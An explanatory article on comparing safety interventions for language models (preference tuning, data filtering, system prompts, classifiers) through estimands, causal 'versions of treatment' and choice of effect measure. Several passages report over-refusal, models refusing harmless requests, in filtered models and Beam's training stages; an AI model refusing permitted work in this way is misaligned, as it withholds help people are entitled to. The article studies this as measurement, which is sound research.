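# Comparing how much different safety interventions reduce harmful outputs from language models

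## What do preference tuning, data filtering and system prompts each change?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using numerical weights set during training. After its first training on web text, a model will write abuse, dangerous technical instructions or encouragement to self-harm if the prompt leads that way. Developers therefore change the model or the system around it to reduce harmful outputs, and each such change is called an intervention. Preference tuning adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that people have marked as better. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. Developers and academic researchers publish figures on how much each intervention helps.

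Suppose three teams each report halving harmful outputs. The tuning team sent its model 100 requests for harmful help before and after tuning, and paid contractors to read the responses. They marked 40 as harmful before tuning and 20 after. The filtering team trained one model on all of its text and another on the same text without the dangerous biology, then gave both an exam. The first model answered 40% of the dangerous questions correctly and the second 20%, and the team counted each correct answer as a harmful output. The prompt team wrote a paragraph of instructions for an existing chatbot and had another language model grade the transcripts, which marked 40 as harmful without the instructions and 20 with them.

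A halving of harmful outputs is measured against a baseline, which is the model or system without the intervention. The tuning team's baseline is its own model from a few days earlier, before tuning. The filtering team had to train a separate model from scratch without filtering the data, and the prompt team deleted a paragraph from the system prompt.

In each case, the harmful-output rate fell. This is the share of test prompts that get a response a judge labels harmful. When testers design the prompts, or the way they present them, to defeat the safeguards, this share is called the attack success rate (ASR). The judge can be a person, a word list that looks for set phrases, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function J that takes a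 response and its prompt and returns 0 or 1. The paper distinguishes J from a second function, s, which gives the verdict that a perfect application of the harm criteria would produce. Testers want to know s, but they only have the labels from J.

That gap is one reason to separate the number a study obtained from its estimand, the exact quantity it is trying to estimate. To state an estimand for a harmful-output rate, a team has to define what counts as harmful, which population of prompts the test set represents, and the test conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, while the claim that the treatment is better for patients in general is about two estimands. If the researchers had followed one group for three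 years and the other for only two, the figures would not support that claim, however many patients had enrolled.

The three halvings are hard to compare because they measure different things. One is an estimate of how often contractors would object to responses across a population of harmful requests, and another is an estimate of how often a model gets dangerous biology right. It is also unclear what counts as the system under test. Chouldechova and colleagues include the system prompt in the tested configuration, along with the limit on response length and the temperature (which sets how random the choice of tokens is). The prompt team's only intervention is therefore to change something that the other two teams hold fixed, or perhaps forget to report.

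### Preference tuning

The standard method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which had only learned to continue web text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors provided the feedback.

The work starts with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good responses to prompts, and the model goes on training with those responses as its text. The training set here had about 13,000 prompts. Then the contractors rank responses instead of writing them, between four and nine for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A separate reward model learns to give each response a score that fits the rankings. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring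 one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

In the reinforcement learning phase, the language model writes responses to further prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fine-tuned model that training started from. The divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved from that model's, and a larger β keeps them closer. Without the penalty, the model would start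 producing odd text that the reward model overrates.

Preference tuning takes harm into account only through the people who rank the outputs and the guidelines they follow. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. They write that perhaps the greatest limitation of the resulting model is that it mostly does what the user asks, even when that could lead to harm.

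In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked every response safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model and the harm data trained a cost model. Reinforcement learning then maximised reward under a limit on average cost, with a penalty weight that rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. After three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful had fallen to 2.45%, from 53.08% for the baseline, Alpaca-7B, a small model with ordinary instruction training. The evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 categories with a tenth of the prompts that researchers had collected by trying to break the model, so the figure is partly a plain harmful-output rate and partly an attack success rate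 (ASR). In a side experiment, the team replaced the two rankings with a single overall preference, and harmlessness improved much less.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal with less machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

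The left side is the probability that the ideal tuned model gives response y to prompt x. On the right, π_ref is the reference model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is hopeless to compute in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the score in terms of the two models:

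$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. Put the rest into the formula for preferences and the reward model is gone. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that depends only on the language model and its reference:

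$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) \big) \Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

𝒟 is the collection of human comparisons, each one a prompt x with the response people preferred, y_w, and the one they didn't, y_l. 𝔼 is the average over that collection. π_θ is the model in training and θ its weights, while π_ref stays frozen. The ratio ρ(y) is the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of response y since the start, and β sets how much a given shift counts. (The drift penalty of RLHF hasn't vanished: the reference model carries it implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.)

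At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket after σ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the bracket becomes 0.1 × log 4, about 0.139, and the loss for that pair falls to about 0.626. Each update pushes the probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Training is therefore close to ordinary supervised learning, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also notes. Like RLHF, this loss contains no measure of harm. If the comparisons favour refusing dangerous requests, the model will refuse more, but swapping the labels would train it to comply.

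In the formula for the ideal tuned model, preference tuning multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor that rises with the response's score. If the reference model gives a harmful answer to a prompt half of the time and refuses the other half, and the refusal scores 4β higher, the odds of the harmful answer fall by a factor of e⁴, about 55, which leaves it at 1.8% of responses. No finite difference in score would reduce it to zero. A real network only approximates this ideal, and tuning probably does disturb some of what a model can do. Still, Rafailov and colleagues describe the aim as selecting desired behaviour from a model's "very wide knowledge and abilities". The literature often calls this changing the model's willingness, meaning only the probability that it attempts what a prompt asks.

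The natural baseline is the model just before preference tuning. Developers can get this model with almost no extra effort, because the tuning procedure produces it along the way. Ouyang and colleagues report that training their largest fine-tuned model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and the full RLHF version took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Outsiders have more difficulty getting the baseline, because companies that sell access to a tuned model seldom offer the untuned one as well.

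There is also more than one "before", and the choice can reverse the result. With an instruction to be respectful in the prompt, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. But when human raters compared GPT-3, the supervised fine-tuned model and InstructGPT, all at the largest size, they found the fine-tuned model the least toxic. RLHF reduced toxicity if GPT-3 is the baseline and raised it if the fine-tuned model is. (Raters also liked the fine-tuned model's text least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate responses, which is one way to avoid being toxic.)

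### Data filtering

Data filtering happens earlier than preference tuning. It removes harmful text from the data used for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token across hundreds of billions of tokens. The aim is to keep the model from learning harmful material that it could later repeat.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a full pipeline for filtering text related to biological weapons out of training data. The team first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents to make a blocklist. A simple text search then finds the documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, and these go straight into the training set. The rest go to a classifier that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that each document contains the unwanted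 knowledge, and the pipeline drops those that score above a threshold. Training a model from scratch on the remaining text is the expensive step.

The choice of threshold depends on which mistakes are considered worse. A low threshold catches nearly all of the dangerous text but also removes a lot of harmless biology, while a higher one lets some dangerous text through. O'Brien and colleagues leaned towards removing too much. Their stronger filter skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist catches, which is 8.42% of pretraining documents. Their weaker filter uses the classifier in the last stage of training, where it removes 4.96% of documents, just over half of the 9.36% that the stronger filter removes at that stage.

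A team can also rewrite dangerous text instead of deleting it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers to contain false biology, but found no convincing gain over deletion alone.

Deleting whole documents is crude, since a harmless article may have one dangerous paragraph in it and a dangerous one is mostly ordinary prose. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens. They worked with a harmless stand-in and tried to produce models that are bad at medicine but still good at biology. A small classifier looks at the words on both sides of each token (without them it couldn't tell a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer) and estimates the probability that the token is medical. For tokens above the threshold they compared two treatments:

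- With loss masking, the medical token stays in the text, so the model can use it as context for later words, but training ignores how well the model predicted it.
- With removal, a neutral placeholder replaces the token, and training ignores the prediction there as well. The model never sees the word, at the price of text with holes in it.

The researchers varied the filter's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a model at each setting. For the same loss in the ability to predict medical text, token filtering harmed prediction of biology text less than document filtering did. A model trained on unfiltered text would need only about one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as badly as the largest token-removal model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, and about one thirtieth to match the document-filtered model of the same size. This is a good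 measure of what filtering does, but it can't be converted into a harmful-output rate.

The natural baseline for a data filter is a model with the same architecture and amount of training, but trained on unfiltered text. Unlike with tuning, this baseline takes far more compute than the intervention. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the compute that went into training their models, while the baseline requires a second full pretraining run. Their models each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The published experiments are small because few teams could afford to train an unfiltered version of a leading commercial model just for comparison.

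A fair comparison between a filtered model and its twin also takes care, because filtering shrinks the training set. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some text in the filtered models' training so that the token counts matched. In the version that used the classifier late in training, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text roughly the same. Otherwise, a drop in dangerous knowledge might only reflect that the model was trained on less scientific text.

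### System prompts and classifiers

A system prompt changes no weights. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, write the response to a user's query q as

$$r = \text{LLM}(s \oplus \mathcal{F} \oplus q)$$

where s is the system prompt, F is an optional set of example exchanges, and ⊕ just means joining pieces of text end to end. The model predicts each token from all the text in front of it, so the words in s shift the probabilities of everything that follows, for that conversation only. Wang and colleagues separate role-oriented prompts, which tell the model what it is ("You are a safe AI assistant"), from task-oriented prompts, which tell it what to do ("Generate safe responses").

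A system prompt changes the instructions a model is given, but their effect depends on how tuning has taught the model to treat instructions. For example, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, but not when Ouyang and colleagues removed it. When they told both models to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Tuning had made the model more responsive to both kinds of instruction.

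The baseline for a system prompt is the same model with the prompt deleted, which requires no training and takes a minute to set up, plus the time to rerun the test. Deleting the prompt changes more than the safety wording, so a careful team would also test a neutral prompt of about the same length.

Classifiers can filter a running system's inputs and outputs as well as its training data. An input classifier scores the user's message and can block it before it reaches the model, while an output classifier scores the response and can withhold it. They change what reaches the user but leave the model just as likely to produce harmful text. This works only where the developer keeps the weights and sells access, because anyone with their own copy of the model can run it without the classifier. The baseline is the same system with the classifier switched off, which is again easy for the operator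 to test. The operator can also have the classifier record its verdicts without acting on them, and so measure the rate of harmful outputs with and without it from a single set of responses.

| Intervention | What it alters | When it acts | Natural baseline | Cost of running the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning | Willingness | After pretraining, before release | The model just before preference tuning | Near zero for the developer; outsiders often have no access |
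| Data filtering | Knowledge | During pretraining | A twin trained on unfiltered text | A second pretraining run |
| System prompt | Instructions in force | In every conversation | The same model with an empty or neutral prompt | A minute, plus the test itself |
| Input or output classifier | What reaches the user | In every conversation, before or after the model responds | The same system with the classifier off | Low for the operator; outsiders seldom can |

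### What a model can do and what it agrees to do

Teams tend to test for the thing they tried to change. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a multiple-choice exam, with four options per question, on biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but often accompanies weapons-relevant knowledge. The models had no chat training, so they didn't tend to refuse, and the exam had no option to decline. It therefore measures capability, though imperfectly. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original question set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team relied on harder subsets, one of which excludes every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. Dai and colleagues sent requests to a chat model and asked people whether the responses were safe. A refusal passes that test whether or not the model could have answered, so the test measures willingness.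 Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most studies of attacks on safeguards treat safety and refusal as the same thing.

If the teams swapped tests, much of both effects could disappear. A model with thorough refusal training may still pick the right answers in an exam, because it keeps most of its knowledge. A filtered model can lack the knowledge and still answer. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, the models tended to answer, but badly. One response described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". A judge scoring only compliance would count that response as a success for the user, so Rathi and Radford had theirs score correctness, along with relevance and coherence.

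The same experiments show that a model that has lost a body of knowledge can still learn to refuse questions about it, but how well it learns seems to depend on how the filter removed the text. After filtering, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Refusing harmless requests in this way is called over-refusal.

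Filtering training data reduces a model's capability only for some harms. Building a weapon requires precise facts that appear in a small part of the training text, while writing an insult requires no such facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this difference explains why their filtering worked well for biology, while models that other groups trained on text filtered for toxicity sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered models. They haven't tested this hypothesis directly. If they are right, a team that filters for toxicity should expect to still need a willingness test. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also did well on dangerous questions when the prompt included the relevant passage, so a prompt can supply knowledge that filtering removed.

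Preference tuning and data filtering can each halve the harmful-output rate, but in different ways. Suppose a model attempts 80% of dangerous requests, and half of its attempts contain correct and usable information. If the judge counts only usable answers as harmful, and the two proportions are independent, the harmful-output rate is 40%. Preference tuning that cuts attempts from 80% to 40% lowers the rate to 20%, as does filtering that cuts the usable share from a half to a quarter. The tuned model would still do as well as before on an exam with no option to decline. If the judge counted every attempt as harmful, the filtered model's rate on the original requests would be 80%, the same as without filtering. A system prompt that tells the model to decline such requests would reduce attempts, as tuning does, but only while the prompt is in place.

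## Is there one effect of "safety training"?

Tuning, filtering and prompting are often all called "safety training", although prompting involves no training. A statement such as "safety training cuts harmful outputs by 24 points" is a causal claim that compares how a model behaves with safety training to how the same model would have behaved without it. Statisticians write such claims in terms of potential outcomes. The potential outcome Y_j(a) is the result unit j would have if its treatment A were set to a, whatever treatment it actually got. Here the unit is a starting model, A is 1 with safety training and 0 without, and Y is the harmful-output rate on a fixed set of prompts with a fixed judge. The percentage-point reduction for that model is Y_j(0) − Y_j(1).

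Medical researchers can't observe one patient's outcomes both with and without an operation, so *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues, 2019) focuses on average effects in a population. Developers can observe both outcomes for a model by copying it, tuning one copy and leaving the other alone. The difficulty with "safety training" is that Y_j(1) is well defined only if a model has one harmful-output rate under safety training.

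### Consistency and versions of treatment

An assumption called consistency connects potential outcomes to data. A unit that in fact received treatment a shows the outcome it would have had if someone had set its treatment to a:

$$Y_j = Y_j(a) \quad \text{when } A_j = a$$

*Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) mentions a debate over whether this equation is an assumption or a theorem, and notes that when a study could be run many times, the two sides need only match in distribution. That suits language models, whose responses vary from run to run. The equation can fail when the treatment is vague, even though it looks obvious. Goetghebeur and colleagues illustrate this with a programme that encourages mothers to breastfeed, where the outcome is the baby's weight at three months. Some mothers who start breastfeeding continue for the full three months,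 others stop early, and some add formula. "Starting breastfeeding" therefore doesn't determine a baby's weight, and getting more mothers to start may not give the result seen in those who chose to.

VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the version its own symbol. Y_j(a, k) is the outcome for unit j under treatment a when it comes in version k. The label "a" has a single effect on each unit only if the versions are interchangeable, a condition called treatment-variation irrelevance:

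$$Y_j(a,k) = Y_j(a,k') \quad \text{for every unit } j \text{ and all versions } k, k' \text{ of } a$$

Their main example is surgery, where each surgeon counts as a different version of the treatment. If a patient would survive under one surgeon and die under another, "the effect of surgery" on that patient is not well defined, although the effect of surgery by a particular surgeon may be.

The condition can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, tuning and a cautious system prompt might have the same effect on exam scores but very different effects on how often the model refuses a dangerous request.

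For harmful outputs, "safety training" fails the condition because it covers interventions with different effects. If the judge counts every attempt as harmful, tuning can halve a model's rate of harmful outputs while filtering leaves it unchanged. Y_j(1) therefore has no single value, even with the same model, prompts and judge.

Y_j(0), the outcome without the intervention, can be just as vague. For InstructGPT, either GPT-3 or the supervised fine-tuned model could count as the model "without RLHF", and the conclusion about RLHF's effect on toxicity depends on which one is used as the baseline.

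The obvious fix is to treat each version as a separate treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan agree that this restores the condition, but it leaves less data for each version and helps little when nobody recorded which version a unit received. Outsiders who study commercial models often have this problem, since companies don't always publish how they trained them.

### An average over the mix

Suppose an analyst pools the versions anyway, and compares models that had some kind of safety training with models that had none. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that the estimate can still be causal. What it estimates is an average over the versions in the mix studied. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, gives a compact form of the result, which for a reduction reads:

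$$
\begin{aligned}
&\sum_{c} \big\{ E[Y \mid A{=}0, c] - E[Y \mid A{=}1, c] \big\}\, P(c) \\
&\quad = \sum_{k,c} E[Y_k \mid c]\, P(k \mid A{=}0, c)\, P(c) \;-\; \sum_{k,c} E[Y_k \mid c]\, P(k \mid A{=}1, c)\, P(c)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here c stands for a model's characteristics before treatment, such as its size. Y_k is the outcome under version k, and P(k | A=1, c) is the share of version k among treated models with characteristics c. The first line is an ordinary adjusted comparison, which requires no knowledge of the versions. For each kind of model, the analyst subtracts the average rate with safety training from the average rate without it, then weights the differences by how common each kind is.

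In causal terms, the second line is the result of a hypothetical randomised trial. Each model in the treated arm gets a version of safety training drawn at random from those that treated models of its kind actually received. Each model in the untreated arm gets a version of "no safety training", drawn in the same way from those that untreated models of its kind had.

The two lines are equal under three assumptions. First, consistency holds for each version. Second, among models with the same characteristics, the version a model received is unrelated to how it would respond to any version. If developers tuned only the models that were already well behaved, the estimated effect of tuning would include good behaviour that tuning didn't cause. Third, given the version and c, the label "safety training" carries no further information about the outcome. This is always true if each version belongs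 under only one label.

For a worked example, take models that all have a harmful-output rate of 40% without any intervention. Preference tuning brings the rate to 10%, a reduction of 30 points, and a system prompt brings it to 30%, a reduction of 10. The characteristics c play no part, so the formula becomes a weighted average. In a sample where 70% of the treated models had tuning and 30% had the prompt, the reduction is

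$$0.7 \times 30 + 0.3 \times 10 = 24 \text{ points}$$

| Share with tuning | Share with a system prompt | Harmful-output rate with "safety training" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 30 points |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 24 points |
| 30% | 70% | 24% | 16 points |
| 0% | 100% | 30% | 10 points |

The average reduction from safety training could fall from 24 points in one survey to 16 in the next without either intervention becoming less effective or either survey being wrong. This would happen if tuning reduced harmful outputs by 30 points, prompting reduced them by 10, and developers moved from tuning to prompting between the surveys. Between studies, a shift like this would appear as statistical heterogeneity. Neither average would describe any individual model, since each model's reduction would be either 30 or 10 points.

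The formula uses the mix among models that received safety training, which can differ from the mix if every model received it. Suppose half of all models come from large companies and half from small ones. The large companies treat 90% of their models, always with tuning, and the small ones treat 30%, always with a system prompt. Company size makes no other difference. If every model were treated with its maker's usual method, half would have tuning and half a prompt, and the average reduction would be 20 points. But three quarters of the treated models come from large companies, so a plain comparison of treated and untreated models gives a reduction of 25 points.

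VanderWeele and Hernan work through a similar medical case, in which a patient's health plan affects both the chance of having surgery and the choice of surgeon. An analyst who ignores the health plan estimates a benefit of 27.1 percentage points, but surgery for everyone would bring a benefit of 28.6. To correct this, the analyst can compare patients within each health plan, or models from companies of the same size, and then average over the whole population. In the example with companies, this recovers the 20 points. The 25 points are also a causal effect, provided there is only one version of "no safety training", but only for the models that actually received safety training. In a randomised trial the two figures would agree on average, because nothing about a model could influence whether it received the training.

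An average over unknown versions is hard to use. VanderWeele points out that nobody could run the imaginary trial without knowing what to assign, and that it becomes hard to judge whether the assumption about confounding is plausible. The choice of c also affects the average, because holding certain characteristics fixed may rule out some versions.

### Versions within one label

Replacing "safety training" with "preference tuning" removes some of this vagueness, but two teams that use preference tuning can still differ in the preference data, the starting model and what they train the model to maximise. InstructGPT and the model that Dai and colleagues tuned differ in all three. In a side experiment, Dai and colleagues used a single overall preference, and harmlessness improved much less than with their main method. Because this comparison was made within one project, it is good evidence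 that versions of preference tuning aren't interchangeable.

The starting model is a different kind of variation from the preference data and the training target. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariates, which belong to the patient, from versions, which belong to the treatment. In surgery, the patient's genes are a covariate and the surgeon's skill is a version. By this division, the starting model is a covariate, while the preference data and the training target are part of the treatment. A team can deal with a different starting model by rerunning the same recipe on it, but must describe and test a different recipe as a different treatment.

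The division is less clean when a recipe uses other models as tools. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) documents the safety work on Beam, a model of 501 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. The work has four parts:

- Pretraining filters removed duplicated text, sexual content and sensitive personal data. Filters aimed at individual harms are a plan for future models, so this has little in common with the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues beyond the name.
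- In supervised fine-tuning, a copy of the pretrained model learned from examples of reasoning and answers, of which 1.6% concerned safety. To produce these, another model first answered requests with the company's safety policy in its system prompt. A judge model threw out answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and a further model rewrote the rest. The policy was absent from the prompt during training.
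- In reinforcement learning, a judge model rewarded refusing harmful requests (or steering the user elsewhere) and answering harmless ones. There were five harmful tasks for every harmless one, and the safety tasks had a 5% weight in the overall training mixture.
- Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate others, then merged this "safety teacher" with a second teacher trained for coding and reasoning.

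It is hard to say which of the earlier labels fits. The supervised examples began as responses to a system prompt and were then used to train the model's weights. The reinforcement learning used a judge's verdicts, whereas InstructGPT's used a reward model fitted to human rankings.

Different stages of training can also have opposite effects. Reinforcement learning raised the model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its compliance with harmless requests by 10.5%, both relative to the supervised model. Distillation then lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the two stages together raised harmful refusals by about 3.5% and lowered harmless compliance by about 1.6%. Someone who measured Beam's safety training before distillation would have found more than twice the gain in harmful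 refusals and a much larger drop in harmless compliance.

These figures start from the supervised model, so they leave out whatever filtering and supervised fine-tuning contributed. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, but these rates don't measure how much safety training changed its behavior. To measure the combined effect of all four parts, Reflection AI would need to compare Beam with a version trained without any of them, which would require a second pretraining run on 23.8 trillion tokens.

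One comparison in the report changed only the size of the safety teacher, keeping the data and recipe fixed. Increasing the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms on an early version of the company's test, but it also lowered the rate at which the model handled harmful requests correctly by 3.1%. The teacher receives safety training itself and then becomes part of Beam's, so versions of the same recipe can have quite different results.

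### When the effect of a bundle is the right one to want

The effects of bundles are still useful to know. A developer deciding what to release chooses between whole packages and wants to know which one leads to fewer harmful outputs. It may not care which component caused the reduction.

Many medical treatments also come in several versions. VanderWeele and Hernan defend using the average effect of surgery because patients often can't choose who operates, and a health service comparing surgery with radiation can't send every patient to its best surgeon. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* considers liver transplantation a treatment with several versions, since donated livers differ in quality, but still estimates survival after a transplant to help allocate livers. Goetghebeur and colleagues write that multiple versions "should not deter us" from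 the most relevant definition of a treatment, though they want the definition to be as precise as the data allow.

Sometimes researchers want to know the effect of the whole bundle. In *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine*, Béal and Latouche (2020) evaluate algorithms that choose a cancer drug based on the genetics of a patient's tumour. The treatment is the algorithm, and the versions are the drugs it may recommend. They propose comparing the algorithm with giving everyone one standard drug, with letting doctors choose from the same set of drugs, and with choosing at random from that set. The last comparison measures the benefit of matching drugs to patients, since both groups draw on the same drugs. A safety team could make similar comparisons to evaluate a system that picks a safeguard for each request.

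The defence is strongest when the package is fixed and fully described. If a developer applies two complete recipes to copies of the same model and tests both in the same way, the problem of versions doesn't arise, because each recipe is one version. The difference between the results is the effect of choosing one recipe over the other for that model. Beam's recipe could be one side of such a comparison, but "safety training" is too vague a description for an engineer to follow.

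If the versions vary, the average effect is still useful where the result will apply to a similar mix. Goetghebeur and colleagues limit the causal interpretation to settings where the distribution of versions matches that of the sample. Surgery probably comes close to meeting this condition, at least within one health system over a few years. Language models fit it less well because developers can change a training recipe from one model to the next. Developers also choose their own version, so the argument from the patient who can't choose a surgeon mostly doesn't apply to them. It applies better to someone who has to use whichever chatbot an employer provides.

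Even a regulator whose rule requires safety training without saying which kind may not be able to rely on the average, because the rule could change the mix. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss an earlier study of how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. On one reading, people who do less than that would move up to exactly 30 minutes. On another, their times would be spread like those of similar people who already exercise enough. Developers who had done nothing before the rule might well pick the cheapest way to comply. In the worked example, they would write a system prompt and get a reduction of 10 points, rather than the 24 expected from the survey.

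A good average also doesn't show that every version of safety training helps. Suppose 90% of treated models had tuning that cut the rate of harmful outputs by 30 percentage points, and the other 10% had a filter that raised it by 10. The average reduction would be 26 points, which would look like a success for safety training in general. A filter that does harm is plausible, because models trained on text filtered for toxicity have sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. VanderWeele and Hernan add that some version of the control could beat every version of the treatment, if few units in the study received that version of the control.

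The effect of a bundle of interventions also can't be attributed to each of its parts. VanderWeele illustrates this with a study of 76,362 US nurses, which measured social integration by summing scores for religious attendance, community groups, close friends and marriage. The quarter of nurses with the highest totals developed coronary heart disease at a rate about 21% lower than the quarter with the lowest. When the researchers examined the components separately, attending religious services more than once a week was associated with an 18% lower rate, and there was no evidence that any of the others made a difference. VanderWeele warns that confounding may explain even that association. If the association is causal, advice to "be more socially integrated" would lead many people to choose the wrong activity. A developer who copies one component of a successful safety package also risks choosing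 the wrong one, unless someone has tested the components separately and together, as in a factorial design.

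## Which number should express the reduction?

A team that tests the components of a safety package one at a time gets two rates for each component: p₀, the harmful-output rate of the baseline, and p₁, the rate with the intervention. Even if the prompts and the judge were the same both times, the team still has to choose how to express the difference. Three measures are common:

$$
\begin{aligned}
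\text{percentage-point reduction} &= p_0 - p_1 \\
\text{relative reduction} &= \frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0} \\
\text{odds ratio} &= \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Odds are harmful responses divided by safe ones, so a harmful response rate of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one harmful response for every four safe ones. An intervention that does nothing has an odds ratio of 1, and one that removes every harmful response has an odds ratio of 0.

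Suppose intervention A takes one model from 40% to 20%, and intervention B takes another model from 4% to 1%.

| Measure | A (40% to 20%) | B (4% to 1%) | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point reduction | 20 points | 3 points | A |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 75% | B |
| Odds ratio | 0.375 | 0.24 | B |
| Relative increase in safe responses | 33% | 3% | A |

Medicine has the same problem when two drugs have each been tested against their own control group but never against each other. Norton, Miller and colleagues (2012) prove in *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* that the three measures can then rank treatments very differently.

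The last row of the table uses the same data but counts safe responses instead of harmful ones. These rise from 60% to 80% under A and from 96% to 99% under B, so the ratio now favors A instead of B. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) lists this ratio as a separate measure, the survival ratio. Counting safe responses inverts the odds ratio (to 2.67 for A and 4.1 for B) but doesn't change the size of the percentage-point difference, so each of these measures still favors the same intervention as before. A developer could report B's result as either "75% fewer harmful responses" or "3% more safe responses".

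### Which decision each measure serves

Percentage points are the right unit for estimating how many harmful outputs an intervention will prevent. Over 10,000 requests like the test prompts, A prevents 2,000 harmful outputs and B prevents 300. That is one for every five requests with A and one for every 33 with B, a figure doctors would call the number needed to treat. If both models get the same number of dangerous requests and the interventions cost the same, an operator who can afford only one should pick A.

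A relative reduction suits someone who already knows how much harm a system produces and wants to know what share an intervention would remove. If moderators deal with 400 harmful outputs a week from the second model, B would leave them with about 100.

The odds ratio is harder to use for a decision because few people think in odds. When harmful outputs are rare, it almost equals the risk ratio (p₁/p₀). For B, the odds ratio is 0.24 and the risk ratio is 0.25. For A, they are 0.375 and 0.5, so a reader who mistook the odds ratio for the risk ratio would think A reduced harmful outputs by 62.5% instead of 50%. *Clinically useful measures of effect in binary analyses of randomized trials* advises reporting a relative and an absolute effect together, and warns that the odds ratio can't be substituted for the risk ratio.

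Analysts still like odds ratios for predicting what happens at a different baseline. If A were used on the second model, which starts at 4%, subtracting 20 points would give an impossible rate of −16%. Applying A's relative reduction instead gives 2%, and applying its odds ratio gives 1.5%. For B on the first model, the same calculations give 37%, 10% and 13.9%. The last two are lower than A's 20% on that model, but only a test of both interventions on the same model could settle which works better there.

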